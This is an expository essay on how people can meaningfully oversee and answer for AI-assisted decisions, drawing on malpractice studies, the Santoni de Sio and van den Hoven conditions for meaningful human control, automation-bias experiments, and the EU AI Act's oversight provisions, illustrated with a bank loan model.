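This is partly fair to the radiologist, because the warning she dismissed gave her information that a colleague working alone would not have had. How much information it gave her depends on how often the AI is wrong. If nine out of ten of its flags are false alarms, a radiologist who looks carefully and dismisses one is usually right, but jurors hear only about the time she was wrong. Bernstein and colleagues gave some participants the AI's error rates, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this softened their judgments.

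A radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow the AI whether or not she believes it. The hospital's records will show if she overrules a correct flag, but a patient who has an unnecessary scan because she accepted a false one will probably never sue. If she follows every flag and there are nine false alarms for every real bleed, nine patients have unnecessary tests for each one who needs them. She also has some protection if she agrees with the AI when it finds nothing. The loan officer is in a similar position if the bank logs every recommendation she rejects. Fear of liability could then stop people from ever disagreeing with the machine, even though that is their job.

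It could also encourage better habits. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed while using AI. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such findings to choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case.

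A second reading helps patients if the radiologist forms her own opinion before she sees the AI's. But jurors reward the appearance of care, and a hurried hospital could create that appearance by having her click through the scan twice. Neither experiment measured what radiologists do. The participants read only a short summary, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another before they decide.

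## How to design systems for which a person can answer

Like the hurried hospital, a bank can create the appearance of care by requiring a loan officer to approve every refusal, whether or not she can judge it. Campaigners worried about autonomous weapons wanted to rule out such token involvement, so they called for "meaningful human control", under which people stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and are morally responsible for them. But policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, as *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out. The paper proposes two conditions for such control.

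Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extend this account to processes that involve machines and several people. Their tracking condition replaces responsiveness to reasons, and their tracing condition replaces ownership.

### Whether the system responds to the right reasons

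The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The system includes people, so at the bank it consists of the model, the officer and the rule for sending out confirmed refusals.

Whether a system responds to something depends on what it would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and explain it with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer beat Nadal on television and concludes that Federer is this year's Wimbledon champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer did go on to win this year's, so the viewer's belief was true as well as well grounded. He didn't know it, though, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

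Software can also be right for the wrong reason. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. The loan model could be accurate on average while treating a short credit history as if it were a record of missed payments. Accuracy figures alone would not reveal this, but engineers could look for it by editing test files. An applicant's score should improve when they remove her missed payments and stay the same when they move her to a poorer district.

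The officer can make up for a model that fails such a test only if she would reject its recommendation when the file gave her good grounds to. If she confirms every refusal whatever the file contains, the system as a whole responds to nothing that the model doesn't, even though she must still click to approve each letter. She also cannot correct errors that depend on data she cannot see.

The loan officer's approval may still look like control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, such as an intention to brake now, and distant reasons, which are more general. A system can respond perfectly to proximal reasons without responding to distant ones at all. When the officer clicks "confirm", the right letter goes to the right applicant, but her broader reason for doing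 the job, to lend fairly to people who can repay, may have no influence on who receives a letter.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should follow society's traffic rules but need not follow a driver's private interpretation of them. Similarly, the loan model could be under meaningful control without reflecting an officer's dislike of young applicants, provided it followed the law and the bank's policy.

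A system can be under meaningful control even if the reasons it responds to are bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to make an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon to be under meaningful control, because it does what the commander wants. The same would be true of a model that a bank manager used to get rid of borrowers from a poor district. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a stricter view, in which the system must respond to reasons that people ought to act on, not just to those of the person in charge. The stricter view is better for deciding whether to permit a system, but the original is more useful for finding someone to answer for it, since a manager who got what he wanted is an obvious candidate.

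Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that no system responds correctly every time, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. They suggest that a care robot should respond better to signs of distress than a shop robot. Setting such a threshold leaves part of the dispute over responsibility gaps unresolved, because a careful bank could meet any reasonable threshold and still wrongly refuse some applicants.

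### Whether anyone understands both the system and their own role

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that people may justifiably blame her for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to his decision to drink.

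A single person has to understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave it to commanders to decide when to use it. The commanders accept that this is their decision, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the tracing condition, and there is a responsibility gap. A bank could easily end up in the same position:

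| | Understands how the model can fail | Understands that applicants may blame them |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | Yes | No, because they assume the officer catches errors |
| Loan officer | No, because nobody has shown her the test results | Yes, because she approves each refusal |
| Lending manager | No, because he knows only the average error rate | No, because he thinks he has handed the decision to the officer |

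The officer is the approver in name, but she cannot explain the refusals or tell which ones to distrust. Training her would help only if she also had the power to act on what she learned.

Operators have some duty to check whether a system lets them do their job properly. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check, before taking on a task, whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent when it happened. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed him, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers must also make such checks possible. A loan officer with a quota of one minute per file can see on her first day that she cannot do the job properly, and she should say so. If her managers ignore her, responsibility for later errors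 traces back mainly to them.

The person who meets the tracing condition need not be present when the system makes a decision. Suppose the bank puts one manager in charge of the model, and she reads the test results, decides which applicants it may assess, can suspend it, and knows that complaints will come to her. She would meet the condition without opening any applicant's file, whereas the officer who approves every refusal does not. If the model went wrong in a way that no reasonable check would have caught, she would be answerable for the refusals but not necessarily to blame for them. Meaningful human control therefore provides someone who can explain what happened and put it right, but it cannot guarantee that anyone is to blame.

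*Meaningful human control* (2021) tries to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers can build. One is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. The one-minute quota violates this. Another is an explicit definition of the morally sensitive situations in which the system may operate. For example, the bank could send every applicant with a short credit history to a human officer and keep the model out of those decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a city could give automated cars a separate lane if they cannot deal safely with cyclists.

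### Whether telling operators they are accountable works

An easier measure is to tell operators that they are accountable for the result. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, notes that there is surprisingly little research on how this works when people deal with machines. The existing experiments seem to have conflicting results.

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people worked with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had already reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable.

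*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Perhaps accountability made them check a bad aid more carefully. But if the students were evenly divided, each condition had only 13, so the difference could easily have disappeared by chance.

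Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did better than the rest. The researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and it does not show that feeling accountable improved performance. A conscientious pilot may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check her instruments.

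*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl et al., 2023) compared two messages that an employer could give staff. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Some received general information, some also learned that the system could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors made people check more, but telling them they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this correlation does not prove that the warning improved their choices.

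Part of the disagreement probably comes from how accountable participants felt before the experiment. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives at work, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of accountability, whereas students in a laboratory have almost nothing at stake until someone asks them to account for what they did. The way experimenters create accountability may also matter. Expecting to defend a decision in front of someone gives a person a reason to prepare, but a written reminder that the decision is hers may not give her one.

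Neither point explains why the warning about errors worked better, but a simple calculation might. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm from missing it, is greater than the effort of checking. If the loan officer believes that the model is wrong once in 10,000 refusals, making a mistake twice as bad for her still gives her little reason to check. If she learns that it is wrong once in 50, checking becomes 200 times as valuable. This would also explain why accountability might help people who use an obviously unreliable aid. An experimenter could test the explanation by varying both the error rate that participants expect and whether they will have to defend their decisions.

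Until someone does, the bank would do well to combine the two. It could tell officers which kinds of applicant the model tends to get wrong, and ask them each month to explain a few randomly chosen decisions, including ones where they agreed with the model. This would take little time, but it can help only officers who have stopped checking applications. It can't help those who check but miss the errors, as the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot seem to have done.

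### Explanations and the feeling of control

Showing the officer why the model recommended a refusal would give her something to tell the applicant. It might also help her notice when the model had relied on the wrong thing, as the classifier did with snow, but the evidence that explanations help people catch errors is poor. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviews experiments in which explanations failed to make people better at judging an algorithm's advice, and sometimes made them more willing to accept it when it was wrong. An officer who reads "short credit history" may look no further, because it sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan.

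Kupfer and colleagues also varied how far their system condensed applicants' data. People who saw highly condensed data spent less time on the part of the screen that displayed it, and the researchers recommend showing less condensed data. A bank that followed this advice would show the officer the salary and payment record instead of a single score, and she would need longer for each file.

An explanation might also make an officer feel more in control without giving her more control. A bank that judged its explanations by asking officers how involved they felt could not detect this. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) offers a better method, developed for partially automated cars, which compares drivers' questionnaire answers with measurements of their behaviour to see how closely they correspond. In one of the designs it considers, the automation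 gives up control entirely whenever the driver turns the wheel with enough force. A driver might find this design reassuring but still turn the wheel too late.

The bank could do the same with its officers by asking how much control they felt and separately counting how many planted errors they caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected. An explanation that raised only their feeling of control would be no better than a slider that almost never changes a decision.

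### Making people state what they want

Explanations cover what the machine does, but the people who set its goals can be just as hard to question. A manager who tells the data team to maximise profit can later say that he never asked for fewer loans to people in a poor district. The bank could prevent this excuse by making him write down which facts the model may and may not use, and how many wrongful refusals he will accept to avoid one default.

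Köbis and colleagues' results give this some support, because people cheated less when they had to write explicit rules for a machine than when they only set it a goal. But some rule-writers cheated anyway, so a written instruction will not stop a determined manager, though it does leave evidence of what he wanted. Specific rules also take work to write and can't cover every case. For instance, forbidding the use of an applicant's district achieves little if the model can infer the district from where she shops.

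### Judging before seeing the machine's advice

An officer who reads the file and forms a judgment before she sees the model's score cannot use the score as a substitute for reading. Green's review includes evidence that this order can reduce over-reliance, and the second inspectors in Cymek's study kept up their effort when they couldn't see their partner's marks. But judging first is not a complete remedy. The pathology experts also did so, and the AI's advice still led some of them to abandon correct estimates.

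The main drawback is time. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, reading every file would remove much of the benefit of having a model.

The bank could instead have an officer judge a random sample of 100 files without seeing the score, which would take about 17 hours. At an error rate of one in 200, the chance that the sample contains even one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, so sampling is a poor way to help individual applicants. But if the model drifted until one refusal in 20 was wrongful, the chance would rise to over 99%. With a monthly sample, the bank would then have learned within weeks rather than months that something was wrong, provided the officer recognised the errors. The samples would also give the manager in charge of the model the knowledge she needs to meet the tracing condition.

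### Time and authority to overrule the machine

An approver who is not allowed to refuse, or who never has time to find a reason to refuse, has no control. But Green reviews evidence that officials often make decisions less accurate when they overrule algorithms, though their interference would count as influence under an entropy score. So the bank should give officers more authority where they have information that the model lacks, such as a letter explaining a missed payment, and less where they have only a hunch.

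Formal authority also does little if disagreeing with the machine is riskier than following it, as it is for the radiologist. The bank could treat officers more fairly by judging whether they had good grounds, both when they followed the model and when they overruled it. Its most experienced staff would have to spend time reviewing those grounds.

### Records of who decided what

After a failure, an investigator can find the responsible person only if someone recorded what each person knew and did. Memory is unreliable. The pilots Mosier and colleagues studied tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. Along with the model's scores, the bank would need to record which version of the model produced each score, who approved that version and on what test results, what the officer saw, whether she opened the file, and what she thought before she saw the advice.

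Records can reveal a pattern that no single case shows. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that American efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in court include slowing the pace of work and recording decisions to reveal such patterns. One wrongly confirmed refusal could have many causes, but an officer who has confirmed 2,000 in a row, including every planted error, is not checking. Managers can also use these records to watch employees closely, and an officer who knows this may open each file just long enough for the software to register it. If the records cover only officers, they will make it easiest to blame the people with the least power. They should show who set the quota as well as who failed to check.

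### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), so the law would cover the bank's model. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the main provision. It obliges the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

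- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

For systems that identify people from physical traits such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

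The organisation that uses the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which might be too short for a bank that takes many months to discover its error. It must also tell people that it is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the separate duty to monitor the system by following existing rules on internal governance, but they must still appoint competent overseers.

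These rules fit the tracing condition fairly well, because they call for someone who understands the system and can act, but they fit the experiments less well. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to understand the system's limitations, which resembles the warning about errors that worked for Kupfer and colleagues. But awareness of automation bias is knowledge about oneself, and an officer may know that people tend to over-rely on machines yet be sure that she does not. Neither article mentions how much time an overseer should have, although a lawyer could argue that time is part of the necessary support.

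Laux and Ruschemeier note that the law makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, even though the bias also depends on workload and working conditions, which only the user organisation controls. A provider might add a notice to the screen and consider its duty done. They argue that courts and regulators should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, and that technical standards should refer to current research. They also warn that providers may overcorrect and encourage overseers to distrust good advice.

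None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Article 14 alone but postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

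The Commission can also limit the requirements for some products where other safety laws give equal protection. Other systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installed its loan model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. The model in this case went wrong because it kept learning from new repayments, and it is doubtful whether such learning alone would count as a significant design change.

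### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Green objects to the whole approach of relying on human overseers. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. By assuming that they can, he argues, the policies let governments feel justified in using faulty or controversial algorithms. The overseer's presence reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame her. A rule meant to ensure accountability would then make the overseer a moral crumple zone.

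Organisations seem to treat oversight as a formality. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies preparing for the Act tend to assume that an organisational chart proves they have human oversight. A chart might show that the loan officer reports to the lending manager, but not that either of them understands the model.

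Green would replace human oversight as the main safeguard with institutional oversight. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. This suits governments because they answer to voters. A private bank doesn't answer to voters, but a financial regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

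A defender of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems have been applied, not as a substitute for a sound system. Human review can also be very effective, as it was for medical notes made by speech recognition. And if regulators adopted Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a provider could not comply by offering an overseer who catches no errors.

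The reply is fair to the text of the law, but whether it answers Green depends on how regulators enforce the law. A reviewer can easily catch frequent, visible mistakes in medical notes, but would find it hard to catch the rare, hidden mistakes of a good loan model. Regulators could distinguish the two cases by requiring the evidence Green demands, without giving up oversight. Before the bank had an officer approve refusals, it would have to test her with planted errors, under her real quota, and report how many she caught. If she caught few, the bank could not count her approval as a safeguard. It would have to show that the model was good enough to run without her, give her the time and information to do better, or not use the model.
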